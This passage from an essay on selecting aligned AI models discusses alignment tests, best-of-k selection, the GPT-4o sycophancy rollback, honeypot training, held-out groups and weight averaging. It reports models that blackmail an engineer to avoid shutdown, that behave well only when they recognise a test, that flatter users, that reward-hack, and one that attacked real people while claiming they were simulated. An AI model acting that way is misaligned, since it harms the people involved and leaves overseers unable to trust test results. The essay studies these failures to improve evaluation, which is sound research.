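Real candidates often differ more than this, but not always. Some of the models that Schreiber and Goldstein trained on insecure code became misaligned with only one of two seeds, so a developer could have used a test to pick the better seed. The models trained on reckless medical advice would all have failed a test after training, so the developer could only have rejected them all.

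Each failed alignment test is evidence against the training recipe as well as the model. Developers who can do several training runs may do better to test trial models to find out which training ideas produce misaligned ones, then drop those ideas. This raises the share of aligned models before the final selection.

### When to train on a test

The argument for holding a test back assumes that training on it leaves the share of aligned models unchanged. But training on the test might make some models aligned that otherwise wouldn't be. The odds that a model that passes is aligned equal the likelihood ratio times the starting odds, and training on the test can lower the likelihood ratio while raising the starting odds. The table compares four invented cases.

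| Use of the test | Share of models aligned before testing | Likelihood ratio | Chance that a passing model is aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only for selection | 10% | 9 | 50% |
| In training, with no effect on alignment | 10% | 1 | 10% |
| In training, with some effect on alignment | 30% | 3 | 56% |
| In training, with a large effect on alignment | 60% | 1 | 60% |

In the last case, the developers can no longer use the test to tell models apart, but they are still better off for having trained on it.

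Which case applies may depend on when in training the test is used. A weak model early in training may be unable to pass a test dishonestly, so rewarding it for passing could shape its values before they become fixed. The same reward applied to a capable model could teach it only to hide its faults. Nobody has measured the likelihood ratios for real alignment tests well enough to settle this, and the answer may differ from test to test.

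Developers who can afford only one large training run can't reject the resulting model and train another, so they have more reason to use whatever they know about alignment when training it. Rejecting a checkpoint or seed from a small fine-tuning run costs little.

Some tests can do harm even if nobody trains on them. A test that favours models that admit to fewer mistakes is easier for a model that never admits any. Its likelihood ratio could be below 1, in which case developers would do better to keep the first model they trained than to use the test to choose one.

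### Taking the highest score

Most developers rank candidates instead of setting a pass mark. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, give an exact condition under which taking the top scorer makes misalignment more likely. They consider $k$ responses that a model draws independently for one prompt. Let $S$ be a response's score, let $M$ equal 1 if the response is misaligned and 0 if not, and define

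$$\eta(s) = P(M=1 \mid S=s),$$

the chance that a response with score $s$ is misaligned. If $\eta$ never falls as the score rises, the top scorer of $k$ responses is at least as likely to be misaligned as a single random response, and the risk never falls as $k$ grows. If $\eta$ never rises, the opposite holds. The proof is short. The highest of $k$ scores tends to increase with $k$, and the risk is the average of $\eta$ at that highest score.

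Applying the proposition to candidate models is an extension of it. The extension suits models trained with the same recipe but different seeds fairly well, since they are roughly independent draws from the same distribution. The proposition doesn't strictly cover checkpoints of one run, which aren't independent and have had different amounts of training. Still, if a score rises along with misalignment during a run, selecting by that score will favour the more misaligned checkpoints.

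In the table, a third of the candidates have low scores, a third medium and a third high. The last three columns give the chance that the selected candidate is misaligned.

| Share misaligned at low, middling and high scores | One random candidate | Best of 2 | Best of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 20%, 30% | 20% | 24% | 30% |
| 20%, 20%, 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 30%, 20%, 10% | 20% | 16% | 10% |
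| 30%, 10%, 20% | 20% | 18% | 20% |

The proposition doesn't cover the last row, because the risk there falls and then rises. An alignment test could produce this pattern if some of the highest scores came from models that had learned to recognize the test. Searching through more candidates would then undo the benefit of testing. Developers who rejected only the low scorers and chose at random among the rest would face a risk of 15%, less than if they took the best of eight.

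Africa and Mani measured the curve on open models they had deliberately trained to misbehave. They had each model generate responses, selected among them using methods such as keeping the one the model was most confident in, and trained the model on the results. The curve was mostly flat. In one typical case, the share of misaligned responses stayed between 47% and 56% across ten score bands. Training on a single unselected response reduced reward hacking about as much as training on selected ones. They conclude that selection was not the main cause of the changes they saw, and that training on the models' own output probably was.

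Sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with or flattering the user, may be an exception. It fell by 0.7 percentage points when models trained on unselected responses, but rose by 4.2 points when they trained on the responses they were most confident in. When an outside reward model chose the responses, sycophancy also increased, while reward hacking and emergent misalignment decreased. A selection criterion can therefore reduce one kind of misalignment and increase another, and a developer who tests only for the first kind will miss the increase.

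### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A fault can reach users when no test covers it, as happened with an OpenAI update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished rolling it out on April 25, 2025, and began to withdraw it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update passed review. Offline evaluations of subjects such as mathematics, coding and chat generally looked good. In A/B tests, which give a small share of users the new version and compare their reactions with those of other users, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy and was doing related research,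 but its launch process did not test for it. Given the favourable scores, the company chose to launch the update despite the testers' doubts.

OpenAI selected the update using scores that didn't measure the fault, and those scores may even have favoured the worse model. The update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI acknowledges that such feedback can favour agreeable responses. The A/B tests used the same kind of feedback. If users preferred the new version partly because it flattered them, testing it on more users would only have made the wrong choice more certain.

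The programmer Simon Willison (2025) thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over its testers. That is easier to say in hindsight. OpenAI does not report how often testers had raised similar doubts about updates that turned out well. If they nearly always do, such doubts are little evidence of a problem. Not testing for sycophancy was a clearer failure, since the company already knew of the risk. OpenAI has since said it will add a sycophancy test and let qualitative concerns block a launch even when the metrics look good.

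The faults also came from combining several changes that OpenAI had tested separately, each of which had looked beneficial. OpenAI initially assessed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Testing each change separately therefore could not replace testing the finished candidate model.

### How an alignment test becomes in-distribution

Adding the missing alignment test works only while the test differs from the training data. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when the training data resembles the test. They tested models with honeypots, fictional scenarios in which a model can reach its goal through misconduct, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4, an older Anthropic model, misbehaved in 22% of them.

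The researchers first generated similar scenarios and trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which it had resisted the temptation to misbehave. This reduced the rate only to 15%. To get better responses, they then added instructions that led the model to discuss its ethical reasons, and removed those instructions before training. The rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data. However, training on these scenarios did not reduce misalignment on automated audits that the researchers had kept out of training.

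A very different dataset did better. In it, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice, but the model itself faces no temptation and takes no action. Training on this dataset reduced misbehaviour in the honeypots by the same amount with about one twenty-eighth as much data. The model trained on it also did best of the models compared on the audit's overall measure of misaligned behaviour.

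A developer choosing between these two models by honeypot score would have seen almost no difference, since both scored about 1%. But that score is better evidence of alignment for the model trained on advice, because the honeypots still tested it under distribution shift. For the model trained on honeypots, the test had become in-distribution validation. Before comparing models on an alignment test, developers need to know how closely each model's training data resemble the test.

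Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that was trained on such scenarios, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. Kutasov and colleagues report that in situations far from its training data, it still misbehaves much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on the honeypot scenarios. The two models also differ in other ways, so the honeypot data may not be the only reason.

A test can lose its value even if nobody trains on it. In its April 2026 assessment of risks from Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic warns that repeatedly adjusting training in response to an evaluation can have an effect similar to training on it, especially if the adjustments have many degrees of freedom. The company keeps its audits and monitoring out of this cycle, the way researchers hold out a test set. When an audit finds a subtle fault, developers build a small separate evaluation that reproduces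 it, test fixes on that evaluation, and take the training data for the fix from a third source. Anthropic considered the remaining risk of overfitting low for this model, but the most worrying behaviour in the model's early pilot stages was found through internal use, not the evaluation suite.

Developers who test candidate models before reinforcement learning also need the results to hold afterwards. Kutasov and colleagues obtained improvements by training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave) and on stories about well-behaved AIs, and these improvements persisted through reinforcement learning. In a separate project, AI agents devised alignment training, but Anthropic did not check whether the gains persisted after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

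### Models that suspect a test

Even when developers guard their tests carefully, some distribution shift between tests and real use remains, because a model may be able to tell the two apart. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. To measure it in Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic had an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states review transcripts from an automated audit. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that 43% of the transcripts showed signs that the model treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a substantive choice, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models.

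These percentages don't show whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Cheema complains that Anthropic published almost no estimate of either, so readers can't tell how far to discount the audit. Reading the model's written reasoning isn't enough to find out, because Anthropic said the earlier Mythos 5 had significant awareness that it didn't always put into words.

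In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice estimated the effect in a small experiment by placing models in an environment where they could cheat on a task, with or without an opening line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
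| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

Fable 5.2 is the better model in both columns, so a developer would choose correctly between the two models using either one. But Fable 5.2 appears nearly eight times better when the models know about the test, and less than twice as good when they haven't been told. A score from the first condition would badly mislead a developer weighing that improvement against some other loss. The result comes from a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative.

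Test awareness also undermines the Bayesian argument for selection. In the earlier example, the test is right 90% of the time and 10% of candidates are aligned. If 30% of the misaligned models recognize the test and behave well because of it, misaligned models pass 37% of the time, and the chance that a passing model is aligned falls from 50% to 21%. A second test, which would otherwise have raised that chance to 90%, raises it only to 23%, because the models that recognize tests pass both. The first test also increases the share of these models among the remaining misaligned ones, from 30% to about 80%.

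A dispute over Claude Mythos 5 shows how hard it is to interpret a better score. During a cybersecurity evaluation at the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026, the model tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute both found it the most aggressive of the models they tested afterwards. The two disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they knew they were being evaluated.

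Bad behaviour in a test is easier to interpret. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the incident in simulation and found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. The people in the original incident were real, so a model's belief that it is in a test does not guarantee that its actions are harmless. Developers can therefore be more confident in rejecting a model that fails an alignment test than in keeping one that passes.

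## Selection procedures that look beyond in-distribution scores

An alignment test is most informative when the model's training data didn't resemble the test. Developers can arrange this by keeping whole categories of data out of training and comparing candidate models on them. They can also average several candidates instead of choosing one, and keep a final suite of tests that they don't use to make any choices. Developers can do all of this before release, but the evidence that it finds better-aligned models is uneven.

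### Holding out whole groups

Ordinary validation splits examples at random, so nearly every kind of request in the validation data also appears in training. In group-wise hold-out, developers keep entire groups out of training, choosing groups that differ from the training data in the way future inputs are likely to. They can hold out languages, kinds of harmful request, or types of task, for instance by training on conversations and testing on tasks that involve tools. They can also hold out a generation of models, by developing a training recipe or a monitor on older models and testing it on a newer one. Nghiem and colleagues built an activation monitor that looked excellent at first but missed every dangerous checkpoint when they tried it on a larger model.

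Leave-one-group-out, with $G$ groups, works in the same way as leave-one-domain-out cross-validation. If $F_h(D_{-g})$ is the model that recipe $h$ produces without group $g$, the recipe's score is

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G} s\big(F_h(D_{-g});\, D_g\big).$$

The final model trains on all the groups, so none is left for testing it under distribution shift. Developers have to leave at least one group out permanently to run that test. For language models, even a held-out group is not fully separate from the training data, because the pretraining text covers almost every behaviour and language.

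In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) show how much model selection depends on which data developers hold out. Their forecaster predicts, before any fine-tuning, whether a dataset will make a particular model more prone to a fault such as deception or sycophancy. A language model reads the dataset and rates how strongly it encourages the fault and how broadly it encourages misbehaviour. A formula then combines these ratings with how often the fault emerges in general and how prone to it the model being fine-tuned already was. The researchers had to choose between logistic regression, which is a simple formula, and more flexible predictors such as boosted decision trees and small neural networks. They wanted a predictor that would work on models stronger than any it had learned from.

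The table gives each predictor's AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random case where the fault emerged above a random case where it didn't. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5.

| Cases used for the comparison | Logistic regression | Flexible predictors |
|---|---|---|
| New datasets, familiar models | 0.92 | Up to 0.95 |
| Each of 12 familiar models left out in turn | 0.80 | 0.78 to 0.80 |
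| New datasets, five stronger models | 0.79 | 0.74 to 0.77 |

The validation set in the first row contained new datasets but no new models, and it favoured predictors that did worse on the stronger models. It also made every predictor look much better than it was. Validating on held-out models ranked logistic regression first and gave a realistic estimate of its later score.

The margin in the second row is very small, and the final test has only 426 cases, which gives the forecaster's AUROC a standard error of nearly 0.03. Leaving out one model at a time doesn't quite imitate the real task, because most of the left-out models were weaker than some of those that remained. Leaving out the strongest few together would imitate it more closely. The result is also about choosing a forecaster, and nobody has shown in the same way that group-wise hold-out picks better-aligned language models. On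 the image benchmarks in DomainBed, leave-one-domain-out selection did slightly worse than ordinary validation.

The choice of held-out groups can change the result a lot. When Chen and colleagues drew 200 random splits that held out both models and datasets, the forecaster's AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.90. Developers who hold out a single group could easily get an unusually high or low score by luck.

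Scores should also be calculated within groups. A predictor that used only each fault's general frequency had an AUROC of 0.713 over all cases, better than any of the leading language models that the researchers simply asked for a forecast. Within a single fault, its AUROC was 0.5 because it gave every dataset the same forecast, so it could not help a developer decide which dataset is likely to cause deception.

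A good forecaster would let developers reject a dataset before training any candidate models on it. The finished system had an AUROC of 0.801. Removing the training examples it helped to flag usually reduced misalignment on multiple-choice questions, but in an audit of open-ended behaviour the benefit was within the margin of error.

### Averaging candidates instead of choosing one

Developers can also combine candidates fine-tuned from the same model by averaging each weight across them. The resulting model takes no more compute to run than a single candidate. They can average checkpoints from one run in the same way.

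Arpit, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Ensemble of Averages*, explain why this can help under distribution shift. Suppose a recipe can return many models $f$, and let $\bar f$ be their combined prediction, which comes from averaging their log-probabilities and rescaling. The expected loss of one model then splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{CE}(y, f(x))\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{CE}(y, \bar f(x))\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\bar f(x)\,\|\,f(x))\big],$$

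where CE is the cross-entropy loss, the negative log-probability of the correct label. The last term measures how far individual models stray from the combined prediction. It tends to be larger under distribution shift, where near-tied models disagree more, and combining the models removes it. The first term on the right, which includes the errors they all share, remains. Averaging weights gives nearly the same result as combining predictions if the models are close together, because their deviations from the average cancel to a first approximation.

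Cha, Chun and colleagues (2021), in *SWAD*, offer a different explanation, that averaging finds flatter models. O'Neill and colleagues found flatness a weak guide to the quality of fine-tuned language models, which counts somewhat against this explanation. SWAD averages the weights from every training step between the point where validation loss first stops falling and the point where it has clearly risen. Across five datasets, its average accuracy in unseen domains was 66.9%, compared with 63.3% for ordinary training and 65.3% for the best earlier methods. The gain of 3.6 points over ordinary training is about three times what oracle selection added on a similar set of datasets in the 2020 DomainBed study. Averaging can therefore do better than even a very good choice among the original candidates.

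Averaging a model's weights over training can also make validation scores more useful within a run. Arpit and colleagues measured the rank correlation between validation accuracy and accuracy in the unseen domain during training on Terra Incognita, a dataset of wildlife photographs. With a running average of the weights, the correlation rose from 0.21 to 0.90 for one camera location and from 0.03 to 0.52 for another. Part of this increase may be because averaging smooths both accuracy curves, and both rise during training. The correlation between independently trained models stayed poor, so validation accuracy was still a bad way to choose between runs. Combining the predictions of several averaged models gave 68.0% accuracy on DomainBed, about 4 points above ordinary training.

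*Model soups* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) averaged models from different runs. The researchers fine-tuned CLIP, a model pretrained on images and captions, 72 times on ImageNet with random hyperparameters. A uniform soup averages all 72 models. A greedy soup starts with the model with the best validation accuracy, then tries adding the others from best to worst, keeping each one only if it doesn't lower the average's validation accuracy. The table gives accuracy in percent.

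| Model | ImageNet | Average of five shifted test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model on ImageNet | 80.38 | 47.83 |
| Second-best single model | 79.89 | 43.87 |
| Greedy soup | 81.03 | 50.75 |
| Uniform soup | 79.97 | 51.45 |
| Combined predictions of all models | 81.19 | 50.77 |
| Combined predictions, greedy choice of models | 81.90 | 49.44 |

Both soups beat the best single model by at least about 3 points under shift. The greedy soups, which choose models by validation accuracy, did better on ImageNet but worse on the shifted sets than the soups that include every model. The gain shrinks when the best single model is already robust. With a much larger network, the greedy soup scored 85.02% under shift, compared with 84.68% for the best model in the search.

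Weight averaging has worked for reward models too. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, fine-tuned several reward models from one pretrained model with different data orders and hyperparameters, then averaged their weights and used the averaged model as the reward model for reinforcement learning. The resulting policy won 79.4% of comparisons against a policy trained with a single reward model, although the judge was the same language model that had labelled the training preferences. Averaging more reward models delayed reward hacking but didn't end it, and going from six to ten did not raise the peak quality. Averaging checkpoints from a single reward model's run helped less, probably because the checkpoints were too similar.

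The researchers also give a simplified model of why averaging weights could work better than averaging scores. If a share $p$ of runs learn to use a feature, its influence is proportional to $p$ when scores are averaged and to $p^2$ when weights are averaged. With averaged weights, a feature that 90% of runs learn therefore counts about 20 times as much as one that 20% learn, instead of 4.5 times. This suppresses quirks of individual runs, such as memorized wrong labels, but a shortcut that every run learns has $p = 1$ and keeps its full influence.

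### Current practice and where averaging fails

Developers of language models now often average checkpoints at the end of pretraining. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a released base model that averages the last six checkpoints, with more weight on recent ones, and reports that such averages consistently outperformed every checkpoint they included. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) compares 22 averages with the checkpoint that would otherwise have been released. The best was a plain average of the last 13, but the developers did not consider averaging a decisive source of extra capability. Averaging can also be combined with selection, as in *LLaDA2.0* (2025), which describes choosing the best few checkpoints by validation measures such as perplexity and then averaging them.

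These results mostly concern capability. In *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, Zhou and Rodolà (2026) tested how averaging affects emergent misalignment in models with small sets of added weights trained on bad advice. Merging a model trained on medical advice with one trained on financial advice preserved 83% to 96% of the broad misalignment that both had. Averaging a dozen candidates trained on the same flawed data would probably preserve the flaw too.

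Merging a misaligned model in equal parts with a harmless one left only about 1% of its broad misalignment, but the narrow fault faded more slowly. For one medical model, a mix that was 40% harmless model kept 10% of the broad misalignment and 37% of the bad medical advice. A developer who tested that mix only for broad misalignment could conclude that it was safe when it still gave patients dangerous advice.

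Averaging models can also weaken good behaviour. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) reports that averaging an instruction-tuned model with its base model lowered its scores on a test of toxic text towards those of the base model.

Averaging weights also requires candidates that lie in the same low-loss region. A very high learning rate can push a model out of that region, and the fine-tuned BERT models that used syntax lie in a different region from those that relied on word overlap. Reward models pretrained from scratch with different seeds make the most useful ensembles, but their weights can't be averaged. Developers who want the diversity of separately pretrained models have to run every model and combine the scores.

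### Keeping a sealed suite

An averaged model or a model chosen on held-out groups still needs a test that nobody used to build or choose it. The Tülu 3 developers made their decisions using one suite of benchmarks and kept a second, unseen suite to measure how well those decisions carried over. Each skill had a benchmark in both suites. *Tulu 3* reports that the decisions carried over on average, but not for every skill. The table compares the smaller fine-tuned model with versions trained without one source of data.

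| Training data | IFEval (development) | IFEval-OOD (unseen) | MATH (development) | DeepMind Math (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full mix | 72.8 | 17.6 | 31.5 | 32.3 |
| Without persona-based data | 53.6 | 18.0 | 30.1 | 31.8 |
| Without mathematics data | 70.6 | 18.3 | 23.5 | 23.3 |

The two IFEval tests have the same structure but use different constraints. The synthetic persona-based data added 19 points on the development version and nothing on the unseen one. A developer who looked only at the development score would have thought the model had become much better at following instructions in general, when it had mainly learned the constraints in that test. The mathematics data, by contrast, improved both mathematics scores by 8 or 9 points.

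The unseen suite also revealed a smaller problem in mathematics. The models had learned to write answers in LaTeX, a typesetting format that MATH often requires. They also used it on DeepMind Math, where it wasn't needed and interfered with their reasoning and the automatic grading.

The suite had no safety test, however. Removing the safety data lowered the suite's average by only 0.2 points, though it had lowered the model's development safety score by 18 points. A sealed suite for alignment has to test refusals, honesty and other intended behaviour on unfamiliar inputs.

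Later open projects have also held out benchmarks during development. *Olmo 3* describes a base-model suite of 43 tasks with four benchmarks held out to reveal overfitting, and *OPEN-1B* (2026) reports development and held-out scores separately. Because these benchmarks are public, they remain held out only if a developer chooses not to use them. The Tülu 3 team could not tell whether the developers of rival models had used its unseen benchmarks.

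### A procedure for a dozen candidates

Developers can combine these methods. Suppose they can afford four recipes with three seeds each.

1. Before training, list the shifts that matter. Assign some to ranking and others to the sealed suite, and keep both out of the training data. Fix the tolerance for step 2 and the pass mark for step 4.
2. Discard candidates whose in-distribution score is too far below the best, as in Liu and colleagues' accuracy filter. If reinforcement learning comes next, Pass@k may be a better score for this step.
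3. Rank the remaining candidates by their failure rates on the held-out groups. Compare recipes by their averages over seeds first, then choose a seed. The averaged weights of a recipe's three seeds can compete as an extra candidate.
4. Test the winner once on the sealed suite.
5. Report the spread across seeds along with the winner's results.

If the winner misses the pass mark, developers should change the recipe and prepare new sealed tests instead of trying the runner-up. A model that passes may still be misaligned, and how likely that is depends partly on how many candidates were aligned to begin with.

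The table applies the second and third steps to invented results, with 200 prompts for the held-out groups.

| Recipe | In-distribution scores of three seeds | Failure rates on held-out groups | Average failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 71.1, 71.0, 71.4 | 6.0%, 3.0%, 7.5% | 5.5% |
| B | 70.7, 71.1, 70.9 | 3.5%, 4.0%, 3.5% | 3.7% |
| C | 70.6, 71.0, 70.8 | 5.0%, 5.5%, 5.0% | 5.2% |
| D | 61.5, 60.8, 61.2 | 0.5%, 1.0%, 0.5% | 0.7% |

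In-distribution validation alone would select A's third seed, which has the highest failure rate. Recipe D would rank first on failure rate alone, but it may be refusing nearly everything. With D removed, A's second seed has the lowest rate, but only one fewer failure than two of B's seeds (six versus seven). B is the safer choice because all three of its seeds did well, though its average is only about 1.5 standard errors better than A's, treating the results as independent.

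### How many prompts the ranking needs

A measured failure rate of 3% on 200 prompts has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.03 \times 0.97}{200}} \approx 0.012,$$

or 1.2 percentage points. If twelve candidates all had a true failure rate of 3% and failed independently, the best of them would show a rate of about 1.2% on average. A candidate with no failures at all on 200 prompts could still have a true rate of up to about 1.5%.

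The next table gives the number of prompts needed to detect a difference between two candidates 80% of the time, at the 5% significance level. Both candidates answer the same prompts. The last column shows the best case, in which the better candidate fails only on prompts where the other also fails.

| True failure rates | Independent failures | Fully overlapping failures |
|---|---|---|
| 3% and 6% | 750 | 250 |
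| 3% and 5% | 1,500 | 380 |
| 3% and 4% | 5,300 | 780 |

A suite of 200 prompts can expose a bad candidate, but it usually can't rank good ones. Comparing candidates prompt by prompt helps because it removes the effect of differences in prompt difficulty. Chen and colleagues compared each model before and after fine-tuning on the same 200 questions, with 20 sampled answers to each, and could detect average shifts as small as half a percentage point. But sampling more answers to the same questions doesn't show how a model behaves in situations the questions don't cover.

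When the suite can't distinguish between the finalists, developers may reasonably pick any of them or average them. Putting more effort into ranking them makes sense only if the remaining differences would matter to users.

### Compute, flattering tests and unforeseen shifts

Group-wise hold-out requires many extra training runs. With four recipes and five groups, leave-one-group-out needs 20 runs before the final one, or 60 with three seeds. Chen and colleagues named fine-tuning as the most resource-intensive part of their benchmark, and completed only 154 of the 240 possible pairs of training models and datasets, with about 1,000 examples per run. For a large reinforcement learning run, developers would have to hold out groups in smaller trial runs and hope that the ranking of recipes carries over. Weight averaging and a sealed suite need no extra training.

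More tests also give developers more freedom to choose a flattering one. Suppose three finalists are equally good and a developer already prefers one of them. The chance that it comes first on at least one of five independent tests is

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^5 \approx 87\%.$$

A developer who decides which test matters most after seeing the results can nearly always justify choosing the model they already preferred. Fixing the tests and their weights before training prevents this, and publishing all the results lets others check. Using the same tests repeatedly causes the same problem more slowly. The statistical guarantee that Liu and colleagues give for their accuracy filter no longer holds if feedback from the validation data has influenced the candidate models.

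Held-out groups can represent only shifts that somebody thought of, and no rule can find the best candidate for every possible shift. Developers can reduce the problem by asking people who didn't design the ranking tests to write the sealed ones. Similarly, Chen and colleagues suggest leaving whole kinds of fault out of their forecaster's training to see whether it still flags them, but they have not yet run this check. Developers can benefit from weight averaging without naming a shift in advance, although it doesn't remove the errors that all the candidates share.
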